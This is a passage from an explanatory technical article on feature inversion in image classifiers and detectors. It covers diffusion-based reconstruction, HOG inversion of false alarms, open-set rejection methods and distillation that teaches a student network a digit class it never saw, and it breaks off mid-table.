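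A second version, trained as a check on the decoder, also let AlexNet's parameters change. The error at the deeper layers fell sharply, which means that much of it had come from AlexNet's training as a classifier and not from a weakness in the decoder.

The exact values of features often matter little for the recovered image. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced every non-zero value with the same constant, and the image hardly changed. *Readout Representation* (2025) disturbed the features of VGG19, another convolutional network, before searching for an image. For the early and middle layers, the recovered images remained faithful even after large disturbances. This makes inversion robust, but it may also hide small changes in the features that would alter a class score.

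In a follow-up, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), Dosovitskiy and Brox attribute the first decoder's blur to this averaging. They also trained the decoder to produce images that another network, trained to tell them from photographs, would classify as photographs. This gives sharper images, but the decoder must then fill in details that the features do not determine.

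### Sampling with a diffusion model

Instead of averaging the candidates, one can draw a single candidate at random, in proportion to how common it is. For the features (1, 1), a perfect sampler would return (1, 1, 0) three times out of four and (0, 0, 1) otherwise, never a mixture of the two. Differences between samples drawn from the same features show what those features don't determine. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) used this approach before diffusion models were common.

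Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, used a diffusion model that already produced good images from text. They left its parameters fixed and trained an additional network to steer it with features:

1. The classifier processes a photograph up to its last feature map before pooling, which for the network ResNet50 is a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position.
2. The program enlarges the grid to 32 by 32, and a small convolutional network converts it into the form that the diffusion model uses internally.
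3. A trainable copy of parts of the diffusion model processes the result and adds its output to that of the fixed original.
4. The diffusion model removes noise in 50 steps, always with the same text prompt, which asks for a high-quality image but names no object.

The training images came from ImageNet. Training took about two days on two graphics processors for each classifier, and another layer or classifier would need a new training run. Neukirch and colleagues then reconstructed 10,000 validation photographs and passed the reconstructions back through the classifier. The table gives the cosine similarity between the original and recovered features, where 1 means they point the same way. It also shows how often the classifier's top prediction for the photograph was its top prediction, or among its top five, for the reconstruction.

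| Classifier | Features used | Similarity | Same first choice | Among first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | full grid | 0.40 | 63% | 87% |
| ConvNeXt | full grid | 0.61 | 76% | 94% |
| SwinV2 | full grid | 0.57 | 81% | 95% |
| ResNet50 | average over grid | 0.09 | 22% | 47% |
| ConvNeXt | average over grid | 0.18 | 18% | 42% |
| SwinV2 | average over grid | 0.14 | 23% | 47% |

Reconstructions from the features of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and SwinV2, a vision transformer, were close to the originals even in colour and fine detail. Those from ResNet50 usually had the right kind of object in the right place but different colours and textures. Neukirch and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the features themselves, but the classifiers also take images of different sizes, which may explain some of it.

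The agreement on classes is weaker evidence than it looks. A baseline prompted the diffusion model with only the name of a class and its broader category. ResNet50 assigned 68% of these images to the named class, compared with 63% agreement for images made from its own features. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but any clear picture of the right kind of object will evidently do well on such a test. The similarity in features is more informative. It is 0.40 for the ResNet50 images, so they are not close to belonging to the set that inversion is supposed to sample.

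The diffusion model also limits what can appear in the image. Works of art differ in style from ImageNet's photographs, and their reconstructions from ConvNeXt's features preserved the content well but noticeably changed the style. For an object of an unseen class, the diffusion model would probably also fill in familiar details where the features don't specify any.

The newest work on inversion compares averages and samples within one model. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a camera or phone sends a server the features of an image instead of the image. Its method uses the features to predict the average of the candidate images and how they vary around it. It then draws a starting point from this distribution and moves it towards a finished image in several steps, using the features again at each one.

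A single step produces roughly the average. On ConvNeXt, the features of these images were at a cosine distance of 0.105 from the target. Five steps halved the distance to 0.053, although the match in pixels became slightly worse. As with the vanished edge in the two-pixel example, an image can be further from the original photograph and still have more accurate features.

Perera and colleagues also retrained FeatInv on their own images. Their method came closer than FeatInv to the target features on all five networks they tested, for example with a distance of 0.052 against 0.073 on ConvNeXt. No method got below 0.56 on Swin, the transformer among them, so samples still need checking against the target features for each network separately.

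*Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) works backward through an encoder in stages, because deeper layers keep an image's meaning but lose its appearance and spatial detail. It samples at each stage and uses an ordinary decoder only near the input, where the features still contain that detail.

A sample shows what an image with these features *could* look like. Shu instead tries to show what information the features retain from the actual photograph, which someone explaining a particular detection may want to know. The method starts from the chosen features and works back through the layers, using each layer's derivatives at that photograph. Derivatives measure sensitivity, not the earlier layer's values, so the method corrects them with linear maps fitted beforehand on other images. If the chosen features are all zero, the result is blank, so the method does not copy the photograph directly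 into the picture. But it does not show which other images share the features, and one needs to know that for the car in the sea water.

### Comparing encoders and editing their features

Researchers can also use inversion to compare networks. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of decoder for a range of image encoders, to minimise squared pixel error on 115,000 photographs. They take a better reconstruction to mean that the encoder's features contain more information.

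Allakhverdov and colleagues mainly compared SigLIP and SigLIP2, which have the same architecture. SigLIP was trained only to match images with their captions. SigLIP2 was also trained to write captions, predict hidden parts of images, and produce consistent outputs for different views of the same image. They used two separate models, CLIP and a larger version of SigLIP2, to measure how similar each reconstruction was to its original. SigLIP2's features gave better reconstructions by both measures at all four image sizes, from 224 to 512 pixels. Among other encoders, reconstructions were better for those that take larger images and those whose training included tasks about the image itself.

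SigLIP2 clearly did better in the tests on 1,000 images, but the reason is less certain. SigLIP2 also trained on text in many languages, while SigLIP used only the English part of the collection. A poor reconstruction can mean either that the information is missing or that this decoder failed to extract it, just as the search on AlexNet failed to recover colour.

Allakhverdov and colleagues next changed the features and looked at the resulting pictures. They swapped the red and blue channels of 1,024 photographs and computed SigLIP2's features before and after. They then fitted a single matrix $Q$ that turned the old features into the new ones at every position. They required $Q$ to preserve lengths and to undo itself when applied a second time, as swapping two colours does. When they applied $Q$ to the features of new photographs, the decoder's output showed those photographs with red and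 blue swapped.

For example, if there are only two features, one recording red and the other blue, exchanging them leaves their sum unchanged and reverses the sign of their difference. The matrix that does this has eigenvalues 1 and −1. The two requirements force every eigenvalue of $Q$ to be 1 or −1, so these values are little evidence about the encoder. But when Allakhverdov and colleagues fitted an ordinary linear map without the requirements, most of its eigenvalues were still close to 1 or −1, which is better evidence that the encoder represents the exchange in this simple way.

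They also fitted a linear map from the features of greyscale photographs to those of the colour originals. It coloured skin, trees, grass and sky convincingly. The decoder for HOG had coloured grass without any such map, so some of the knowledge of colour may come from the decoder.

*How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?* (Krey, Neukirch and Strodthoff, 2026) extended this to edits that have no simple formula, such as painting a car's wheel rims red or switching on its headlights. An image editor produced the training pairs, and FeatInv turned the predicted features into pictures. In ConvNeXt and SwinV2, one linear map applied at every position often did nearly as well as much larger models. Results for DINOv3 were less consistent. Adding an object, such as a teddy bear on a bed, was harder and worked reliably mainly in the deepest layers of ConvNeXt and SwinV2.

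Edits of this kind can show what part of the features represents. Neukirch and colleagues split ConvNeXt's features for photographs of indigo buntings, a blue songbird, into three parts. They reduced one part at a time to a quarter of its strength and converted the features back into images before and after the change, using the same random noise. The two images differed in the sky for one part, in the bird's head and breast for another, and in the branches and leaves for the third.

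An edit may produce features that no image has. When Neukirch and colleagues mixed the features of two photographs, the features of the resulting picture were usually least similar to the mixture when both photographs contributed equally. A decoder or diffusion model will produce a picture even when no image matches the target features, so one should compute the picture's features and compare them with the target.

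### Covering the set of solutions

Drawing a few samples may miss unusual members of the set. In *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020) try to cover the set for a single unit of a network. They define the unit's *inverse set* as all natural-looking images for which its activation lies between two limits, $z_1 \le a(x) \le z_2$. This set is much larger than the one for a full list of features, because only one number has to fall within a range.

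The program searches for images that differ from each other as much as possible while staying within the limits. An image generator keeps them natural, and the program compares them using another network's features because pixel differences are too sensitive to small changes. It starts with ten images inside the limits and changes them in small steps, making them less like one another and the previous ten. After each step it saves the images that are still within the limits, and it stops when it has 500.

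For AlexNet's "volcano" score, the set included lava flowing through water with no volcano. Images with high and low scores both contained volcanoes, but those with high scores had more lava and smoke. This suggests checking whether AlexNet also mistakes photographs of lava without a volcano for volcanoes. A unit in the network that other researchers had described as a face detector produced mostly human faces at activations of 170 to 200, and furry dog faces at 260 to 300. As with the tennis court, looking only at the maximum would have missed the human faces.

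Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán report more varied images than an earlier sampling method produced. For the volcano, the average distance was 5.58, compared with 4.82 for the earlier method. This is expected, because their program maximises almost the same distance. The images are also limited to what the generator can produce. The generator was trained on images from ImageNet, so it may be unable to produce unfamiliar objects that would also activate the unit.

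Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*, used no image prior at all. They start from the desired class probabilities and undo the network one layer at a time:

1. Turn the probabilities back into class scores by taking logarithms.
2. Undo the layer's non-linear function, which must be one that has an inverse.
3. Compute the least-energy input that gives the required output of the linear layer.
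4. Add a random vector from the layer's null space, and continue with the layer before.

In the three-pixel example, step 3 gives (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). Step 4 can then add 2/3 of (1, 1, −1) to get (1, 1, 0), or subtract 1/3 of it to get (0, 0, 1), so the method can reach both original images. Finally, the program runs the result forward through the network to confirm the probabilities.

Pattichis and colleagues tried this on networks that classify handwritten digits. Every image they show received a probability of at least 0.9 for the intended digit. The images from a one-layer network looked somewhat like digits, but those from networks with two or six layers looked like random noise. Transformer layers cannot be undone in this way, so the researchers searched numerically from random starting images and again found noise. One of these transformers classified 99.8% of real digits correctly.

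The layer-by-layer method does not generate every possible solution, although the paper says it does. Many sets of class scores give the same probabilities, but step 1 always uses the set that adds up to zero. The method also discards samples for which step 2 gives extremely large numbers, and it cannot handle the common function that replaces negative values with zero, because that function has no inverse.

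These noise patterns are fooling images, and they don't show what the network would respond to in a photograph. Finding that out requires the small part of the solution set that looks like photographs, which a method can find only with an image prior.

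## What do inverted features reveal about a false alarm?

When Vondrick and colleagues inverted the features of the sea-water patch, the result looked like a car. The same happened with other high-scoring false alarms. They concluded that HOG caused these errors, and that a better learning algorithm or a larger training set was unlikely to correct them. Later experiments support only part of this conclusion.

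### HOG and paired dictionaries

HOG divides an image into squares, usually 8 by 8 pixels, and describes the edges in each. Hardesty (2013) explains in *Teaching computers to see*, a news article about the study, that 32 numbers describe each square, covering such things as the direction of an edge and how abruptly the shade changes. HOG ignores changes in lighting and amplifies faint edges. When Vondrick and colleagues inverted the features of a photograph of a man in a dark room, a wall, a lamp post and a chair became visible behind him.

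Their inversion method uses a *paired dictionary*, a list of about 1,000 entries that each combine a small picture with a list of HOG features. The same weights $\alpha$ are meant to reproduce both an image patch $x$ and its features $\phi$:

$$x \approx U\alpha, \qquad \phi \approx V\alpha$$

The columns of $U$ are the dictionary's pictures, and the columns of $V$ are the features that go with them. To build the dictionary, a program takes about a million patches and minimises

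$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - U\alpha_i\rVert^2 + \lVert \phi_i - V\alpha_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\alpha_i\rVert_1$$

The last term adds up the sizes of the weights, which keeps most of them at zero. Learning $U$ and $V$ takes a few hours. To invert new features, the program finds weights that reproduce the features from $V$, then applies the same weights to $U$. If the new features are 0.7 times one entry's features plus 0.2 times another's, the picture is 0.7 times the first entry's picture plus 0.2 times the second's. Each inversion takes less than two seconds.

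The method never computes the HOG features of the picture it produces. Those features can differ from the target because HOG is not linear, so adding two pictures does not add their features.

In the extended version of 2015, Vondrick and colleagues computed several pictures from the same features. After the first picture, the program looks for another that also fits the features, with a penalty for resembling the earlier ones:

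$$S_A(x_i, x_j) = (x_i^{\top} A\, x_j)^2$$

The matrix $A$ determines how the pictures are compared, for example by their average colours, their edges, or a single region. A larger penalty makes the pictures more varied but worse at matching the features. The paper shows only one inversion of the sea-water patch, so other pictures with similar features may look nothing like a car. The original photograph of water is one such picture, since its features match exactly.

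### People in place of the detector

The false alarms came from the deformable parts model (DPM), a HOG detector that combines a template for the whole object with templates for parts that can shift slightly. Vondrick and colleagues ran it on PASCAL photographs and inverted some of its highest-scoring false alarms for cars, chairs and people. The errors are baffling in the original patches, where the chair detector responded to buses and the person detector to cherries. After inversion, every patch they selected looked like the class the detector had reported. In Hardesty's example, a standard detector reported a person in an image of an aeroplane flying over a forest, and the inversion showed a blurry woman sitting at a vanity mirror.

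They ran two experiments with people recruited online. The first tested how well people could recognise objects from HOG features. Three people viewed inversions of each of 2,000 patches containing an object, and chose one of 20 categories. Participants were right 38% of the time with paired dictionaries and 19% with the standard HOG diagram, which draws the edge directions as short strokes. Guessing would give 5%. Doctoral students in computer vision reached only 23% with the diagrams.

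Accuracy varied between categories, from 68% for people to 9% for potted plants. Categories that participants found hard also tended to be hard for the detector (rank correlation 0.77). This fits the idea that HOG limits both, but some categories may be harder in any form. Potted plants, for instance, vary a lot in shape.

In the second experiment, people did the detector's task. For each class, the researchers took about 5,000 patches from DPM's top detections, about 20% of which contained the object. They showed participants the inverted features and asked whether the patch belonged to the class. Each patch's score was the average of 25 people's answers. The table compares these scores with DPM's own by *average precision*, which measures how well a ranking puts real objects above false alarms. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.2 here.

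| Class | DPM | People, inverted HOG | People, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Cat | 0.58 | 0.78 | not tested |
| Car | 0.87 | 0.83 | not tested |
| Person | 0.79 | 0.69 | not tested |

Vondrick and colleagues treat humans as an ideal learning algorithm. On this view, if humans do no better than DPM with HOG features, DPM is already close to the limit of what those features allow. They count humans and DPM as tied on cars. They suggest that humans did poorly on the person category because humans are good at "fabricating people in abstract drawings".

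### Were the features to blame?

The chair results show that a lot of information is lost between the photograph and the inverted picture, partly through HOG and partly through the inversion. The dictionary method misses fine detail, and Vondrick and colleagues got more detail from the same features by adding triangles one at a time for several days. People's scores with inverted HOG are therefore probably lower than HOG would allow. The results for the class "person" also suggest this, because DPM beat the human participants, who therefore can't have been ideal learners.

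People beat DPM by a clear margin on cats and chairs. The features must have contained information that DPM did not use, so better learning could have helped with these classes. Vondrick and colleagues accept that "there is still some performance left to be squeezed out of HOG", though they expect larger gains from better features.

If most of the false car alarms had looked like cars, people in the experiment could not have reached 0.83 in a sample where only a fifth of the patches contained cars. The resemblance is therefore probably typical of only the most extreme false alarms. *Taking a Deeper Look at Pedestrians* (2015), a study of pedestrian detectors, illustrates the risk of generalising from the top errors. The detectors' highest-scoring false alarms suggested that badly placed boxes were the main problem. When the researchers removed every false alarm that touched a labelled pedestrian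 and repeated the evaluation, they found that nearly all the damaging errors were patches of background.

For the sea-water patch, the argument depends on how closely its features match those of a picture of a car. If they matched exactly, a HOG classifier could not separate the two. But Mahendran and Vedaldi measured a mismatch of 66% for this inversion method. With a gap that large, another classifier might well separate the water from the car in the picture. Vondrick and colleagues have shown that the error is understandable given the features, but not that it was unavoidable.

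In *Do We Need More Training Data?* (2015), Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues tested directly whether more data would help. They used HOG throughout and collected about ten times as many training images for 11 PASCAL classes, 50,772 instead of 4,609. Detectors built from separate templates, each for one view or type of object, stopped improving at around 10 templates with 100 examples each. Some standard programs got worse with more data until the researchers adjusted the training settings. Adding photographs without the object, such as empty sea, made little difference once there were enough of them.

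This supports the claim about data, at least for simple detectors. But Zhu and colleagues also found that detectors whose templates share parts performed significantly better on the same features, and they write that the early plateau is "not a limitation of the feature space". DPM, which is a detector of this kind, also stopped improving, but a more flexible version that Zhu and colleagues developed made better use of the data. These results are averages over many detections, from 11 classes that include cats but not cars, chairs or people, so they don't show whether any particular false alarm would have disappeared.

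### After HOG

The features were a large part of the problem. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) replaced HOG with features from a neural network but kept a linear classifier for each class. The resulting detector, R-CNN, reached an average precision of 53.7% over the 20 classes of PASCAL 2010, compared with 33.4% for DPM. Average precision rose from 50% to 60% for cars, from 48% to 58% for people and from 17% to 28% for chairs, but from 27% to 70% for cats.

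If HOG had been the main obstacle for cars and much less of one for cats, new features should have helped cars more. Instead, cat detection improved more with R-CNN. But R-CNN also used a different method to propose boxes, and its network had first been trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better features from that of more data. With learned features, the two are hard to separate even in principle, because the training images determine the features. Even if such a detector's features are to blame for a false alarm, more or different data might still fix it.

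Detectors with learned features still produced false alarms on empty background. *You Only Look Once* (2015) found that 13.6% of the top detections from Fast R-CNN, a successor of R-CNN, contained no object. For a later version, Faster R-CNN, *Decoupled Classification Refinement* (2018) attributes the most confident false alarms mainly to the classifier inside the detector. One suggested reason is that the network has to use the same features to name an object and to place its box. Another is that the classifier takes in a very large area around each box, so background near a boat can score highly as "boat". Feature inversion could help test these explanations, but Vondrick and colleagues used it to study detector errors only with HOG. Their inversions of neural network features were blurry, though they preserved rough shapes and colours.

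### Inverting a whole detector

Cao and Johnson (2021), in *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors*, extended visualisation to neural detectors by starting from the output. In *layout inversion*, the user specifies which objects should appear and where, and the program searches for an image in which the detector reports them. Ordinary activation maximisation fails here, because a detector's last steps discard low-scoring boxes and remove duplicates. These steps have no useful gradient. The program works around them:

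1. It runs the detector on the current image and records all candidate boxes before any are discarded.
2. It works out a small change to these candidates that would give the desired result. For each requested object, the best-placed candidate gets the right class and position. Any other candidate that would survive gets the label "background".
3. It changes the image by one gradient step towards these targets, with blurring and a smoothness penalty as the image prior.

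After 1,000 repetitions, the images contained recognisable wheels, windows, faces and shoes. Cao and Johnson then checked whether other detectors found the same objects in them. On images computed from Faster R-CNN, the similar Mask R-CNN reached an average precision of 86%, and RetinaNet, which has a different design, reached 75%. On images computed from RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN reached only 59%. The images are therefore partly specific to the detector they were computed from, and an explanation of one detector's false alarm may not apply to another.

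They also maximised the class score of a single box and left the rest of the image unconstrained. Other objects appeared around it, such as broccoli near a carrot or a surfboard below a person. Across 1,000 runs per class, people appeared in more than 20% of the images computed for "bed", while beds rarely appeared in those computed for "person". As with the dumbbell's arm, these combinations must have come from the detector. But the same detector also counted the extra objects, so it may have reported some that a person would not recognise.

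This suggests looking at the surroundings of a false alarm. A detector that associates people with surfboards might report a person above an abandoned board. Cao and Johnson think detectors probably use such context, but they did not test this on photographs. Their images of small objects had a clear overall shape and context, while those of large objects were mostly disconnected parts and textures. They tested the role of texture by replacing the textures of objects in real photographs, and the class probability fell much more for large objects than for small ones. An unexpected texture is therefore a more plausible cause of a false alarm for a large object than for a small one.

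Layout inversion, like any class visualisation, gives no information about a particular photograph, so it could not show what in the sea water resembled a car.

### Objects that belong to no class

Some false alarms occur for the simpler reason that the network has no class for the correct answer. In an example from *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (2023), a network trained only on the digits 0 and 1 has to label a 2 as either 0 or 1, because softmax divides all the probability between the two known classes.

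Bendale and Boult responded with OpenMax, a replacement for softmax that adds an "unknown" class without retraining the network. It relies on the pattern of all the class scores. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores of other sharks and of whales, whereas a fooling image for "hammerhead" typically raises one score and leaves the related ones low. OpenMax works as follows:

1. For each class, average the full list of class scores over the training images that the network classified correctly.
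2. Measure how far these images lie from the average, and fit a curve to the 20 largest distances. The curve gives the probability that a new distance is abnormally large.
3. For a new image, reduce the scores of the ten highest classes according to how abnormal its distance from each class's average is.
4. Give the total amount removed to the unknown class, and apply softmax to all the scores.

If $v_i$ is the original score of class $i$ and $w_i$ is the fraction it keeps, the new scores are

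$$\hat v_i = w_i v_i, \qquad \hat v_0 = \sum_i (1 - w_i)\,v_i$$

where $\hat v_0$ belongs to the unknown class. Suppose a classifier for cats, chickens and dogs receives a photograph of a teapot and gives it the scores 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. Softmax makes it a chicken with a probability of 0.69. If the scores are so unlike those of a typical chicken that the chicken score keeps only 40% of its value, it falls to 0.88, and the unknown class gets 1.32. With the other scores unchanged, "unknown" now has a probability of 0.37 and "chicken" 0.24, so the program rejects the image. It also rejects images whose highest probability is below a threshold.

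Bendale and Boult tested this on AlexNet with 80,000 images: 50,000 photographs of known classes, 15,000 of classes that ImageNet had dropped before AlexNet's training, and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more than the unmodified network. It was particularly good at rejecting fooling images. For one fooling image of a baseball, the probability of "baseball" fell from 1.0 to 0.00, but for the photograph of rocks it barely changed, from 0.15 to 0.17.

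OpenMax often fails when an unknown class closely resembles a known one, as when both are species of shark, because the pattern of scores is then nearly normal for the known class.

The extra machinery may also be unnecessary. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) found that classifiers that are more accurate on known classes are usually better at rejecting unknown ones. With a well-trained classifier, rejecting images whose highest class score before softmax was low worked about as well as the best specialised methods, or better.

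### Training against inverted images

OpenMax can flag an image as unknown, but it doesn't show why the network chose a class. In *Network Inversion and Its Applications*, Suhail, Tang and Sethi (2024) tried to use visualisation to do both. They trained a generator to produce varied images that a given classifier assigns to each class. For classifiers of digits, clothes and small photographs, many of the images looked unlike anything in the training set, even though the classifier was confident about them. They then added a "garbage" class to the classifier and filled it with such images during training.

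*TIE* (Suhail, Afroz and Sethi, 2025) develops this into a cycle of training, inversion and exclusion. The garbage class starts with random noise. In each of 20 rounds, the program trains the classifier and trains the generator to invert it. It then moves a generated image into the garbage class if the classifier's uncertainty about it is more than half a standard deviation above the average for the training images. The generated images are mostly noise in the first rounds and later resemble typical members of each class.

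The cycle greatly increased the share of unfamiliar images that went into the garbage class. A classifier trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, put 89.5% of pictures of clothes there, compared with 23.4% when the garbage class contained only noise. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested on photographs from the related CIFAR-100 collection, the figures were 83.6% and 39.2%. Accuracy on the known classes rose slightly in both cases.

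A second check is meant to catch the unknown images that escape the garbage class. Suhail and colleagues set its threshold so that 95% of known images pass, then measured how many of the escaped images also pass. For the digit classifier, the best of four scoring methods let through less than 1% of these images. For CIFAR-10 tested on CIFAR-100, the best method let through 66%. Since 16.4% of the unknown images in that test had escaped the garbage class, roughly 11% of all the unknown images would pass both checks.

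A more basic limitation is that TIE trains a new classifier, so its pictures cannot explain a false alarm from an existing one. A detector also already has something like a garbage class, the label "background", but the detector in the sea-water example still mistook the water for a car.

### Showing training images instead

Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, avoid synthetic images altogether. Their method works with an existing classifier and assumes that unknown images usually lie closer to the boundaries between classes than known ones do. To estimate this, it takes the image's features $z$ from the last layer before the class scores. For every class $y$ other than the predicted one, it finds a nearby point $c_y$ in the space of features that belongs to $y$, and computes

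$$D = \frac{1}{C-1} \sum_{y} \frac{\lVert c_y - z \rVert}{\lVert z - \mu \rVert}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\mu$ is the average of the training features. A low $D$ suggests an unknown object. In the simplest version, $c_y$ is the nearest training image of class $y$. A second version, NICE, starts from such an image and mixes its feature values with those of the new image to find a closer point. With NICE, the average $D$ was 0.14 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.07 for photographs of house numbers, which were unknown to the classifier.

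The table compares the method with the best of eight others, averaged over four collections of unknown images. The *false acceptance rate* is the percentage of unknown images a method accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of known images. The *separation* is the probability, in percent, that a method ranks a random unknown image as more suspicious than a random known one.

| Known classes | False acceptance: this method | False acceptance: best other | Separation: this method | Separation: best other |
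|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25.8 | 23.8 | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.8 | 50.5 | 97.1 | 82.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | 33.6 | 35.0 | 92.6 | 90.2 |

The advantage was large on CIFAR-100 but not on the other two collections. Stoica and colleagues suggest that measuring distances to more classes makes the score more accurate, but the gain was small on ImageNet-200, which has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100. The results also depend heavily on the unknown images. With ImageNet-200, the false acceptance rate ranged from 1.6% on one collection of unknown images to 74% on SSB-hard.

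The program uses the same distances to explain a classification, showing the nearest training images of the predicted class and then the nearest ones from other classes. In an example from Stoica and colleagues, a network trained only on the digits 0 to 5 classified an 8 as a 3. The nearest 3s in the training set did not look much like the 8, and some 2s were closer to it in the network's features than any 3. A user who sees this has good reason to doubt the classification.

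These are real training images, so no dictionary or generator can have added anything to them. In one of their simpler methods, Vondrick and colleagues did a similar search, using a weak detector to find patches that matched the features, but then averaged the matches into one blurred picture. Separate images are sharper, but the user has to guess what they have in common with the new image. Stoica and colleagues offer only individual examples and have not yet tested whether the explanations help people. On this digit network, the underlying method also accepted 44% of the unknown digits.

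Unlike inversion, such a search could show which training cars are closest in HOG features to the patch of sea water that was detected as a car. The nearest background patches would also show whether the detector had already been trained to reject similar water. If it had, more photographs of the sea would probably not have helped.

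## How can a classifier recognise a class missing from its training images?

A network trained on ordinary labels should be unable to recognise a class with no training examples. The small network that recognised the omitted 3s learned instead from a larger network's probabilities for all ten digits.

### Softened probabilities

In *distillation*, one network (the student) learns to copy the outputs of another (the teacher). The student's target for each image is the teacher's full list of class probabilities, called a *soft label*, instead of the single correct class.

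A well-trained teacher is usually so confident that nearly all the probability goes to one class. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean therefore divide every class score by a number $T$, the *temperature*, before applying softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of class $i$ and $q_i$ is its softened probability. With $T = 1$ the formula is ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal. The student trains at the same temperature as the teacher and uses $T = 1$ after training.

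Suppose the teacher receives a smudged 8 whose left-hand strokes are faint, so that it looks a little like a 3.

| Digit | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 0.993 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.15 |
| each other digit | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.055 |

An untrained student gives each digit a probability of about 0.10. A training step changes the student's score for each digit in proportion to the teacher's probability for that digit minus the student's. At $T = 5$, the teacher's output for the smudged 8 therefore raises the student's score for "3" in proportion to 0.05, whereas the ordinary label "8" would have lowered it in proportion to 0.10.

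The teacher gives a clean 8 a score of 0 for "3" and a softened probability of 0.06, and training on this image lowers the student's score for "3". To fit both this image and the one with faint left-hand strokes, the student has to score "3" higher when those strokes are faint. A real 3 lacks those strokes entirely, so the student can give it a high score for "3" without having trained on one. At $T = 1$, the teacher's probabilities for "3" would be 0.007 for the image with faint strokes and 0.00005 for the clean 8, and training on either would lower the student's score by almost the same amount.

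Hinton and colleagues show that, at high temperatures, distillation amounts to minimising the squared differences between the teacher's and student's class scores, after each set of scores has been shifted to average zero. If both networks are linear classifiers, the teacher's score for "3" on each training image gives one equation for the student's unknown weights. With enough images that vary independently, the only solution is the teacher's weights, apart from a pattern added equally to every class's weights, which does not affect the softmax output. The student's picture of a 3 would then match the teacher's, unlike the photographic negative that ordinary labels produce.

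### The omitted 3

Hinton and colleagues trained a teacher network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units on all 60,000 MNIST training digits, shifted at random by up to two pixels. It made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A smaller network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors when trained on ordinary labels alone, but 74 when it also had to match the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20. The smaller network never trained on shifted images, so it evidently learned something about handling them from the teacher.

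They then removed every 3 from the student's training images.

| Student trained without 3s | All errors | Errors on the 1,010 test 3s | Errors on other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 206 | 133 | 73 |
| After raising the bias for "3" by 3.5 | 109 | 14 | 95 |

The student recognised 87% of the 3s as trained, and 98.6% after Hinton and colleagues added 3.5 to its bias for "3". The *bias* of a class is a constant that the network adds to the class score for every image. The student's bias for "3" was much too low because the teacher had seldom given "3" much probability on the remaining images. Adding 3.5 multiplies the odds of "3" against every other digit by $e^{3.5}$, or about 33. Hinton and colleagues chose 3.5 because it gave the fewest test errors, so the correction relied on labelled 3s, although tuning one number on 10,000 images can hardly have inflated the result much.

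A 2026 reproduction on GitHub, cybertronai's *MNIST distillation with omitted digit "3"*, set the bias without using labels. The program raised it by 2.696, until the student's average probability for "3" across 5,000 training images matched the share of 3s in the full training set, about 10.2%. The student's accuracy rose from 91.88% to 97.82% on the test 3s, slightly above the teacher's 97.43%, and from 97.83% to 98.07% on all digits. These figures come from a single training run.

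Adding a constant to a score doesn't change which images score higher than others. The student must already have learned which images look like 3s, but it lacked an estimate of how common 3s are.

The corrected figures are weaker evidence of this because a network trained on ordinary labels without 3s might also recognise many 3s if its bias for "3" were raised. A 3 tends to get fairly low scores for the other nine digits, and the network would then report "3" for anything that matched none of them. Neither experiment included such a network for comparison. The uncorrected figures of 87% and 92% are better evidence, since training on ordinary labels would have pushed the score for "3" far down.

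Another experiment by Hinton and colleagues largely rules out this explanation. They trained a student on only 7s and 8s. It misclassified 47.3% of the test images, but only 13.2% after they lowered its biases for "7" and "8" by 7.6. Since 7s and 8s make up a fifth of the test set, the corrected student must have recognised at least 83% of the images of the other eight digits, which it could not have done with a rule like "neither 7 nor 8" because that rule doesn't distinguish between them.

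Neither study includes a class visualisation. It would be a further check, because a student that had only learned "none of the others" should not produce a picture of a 3. Correcting the bias would not change the picture, because the gradient of the class score with respect to the image does not contain the bias. The picture would also stay the same if the bias were lowered until the network never reported a 3. A class visualisation can therefore show that a network has learned a class it never reports, but not how readily the network reports a class.

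### A thousand classes from one photograph

The omitted 3 shares strokes with the digits that remained. In *The Augmented Image Prior*, Asano and Saeed (2021) tested how well distillation works when the training images are almost unrelated to the classes. They cut patches from a single 2,560 by 1,920 pixel photograph of a city and trained a student from random initial weights to match a teacher's soft labels for the patches. To get enough variety, they rotated, sheared, flipped and recoloured the patches and pasted parts of some into others.

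The teacher, a ResNet-18 trained normally on ImageNet, classified 69.5% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly. The best student, a larger network, reached 69.0%, although the city photograph contained almost none of the 1,000 classes. A mid-sized student reached 66.2%. The teacher's soft labels for the patches mostly made no sense to a person, though a few patches looked somewhat like the class the teacher assigned, such as "nail" or "slide rule".

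The choice of source image mattered a lot. For the table, Asano and Saeed trained students on patches from different images and tested them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

| Source of the patches | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, after 30 rounds of training |
|---|---|---|---|
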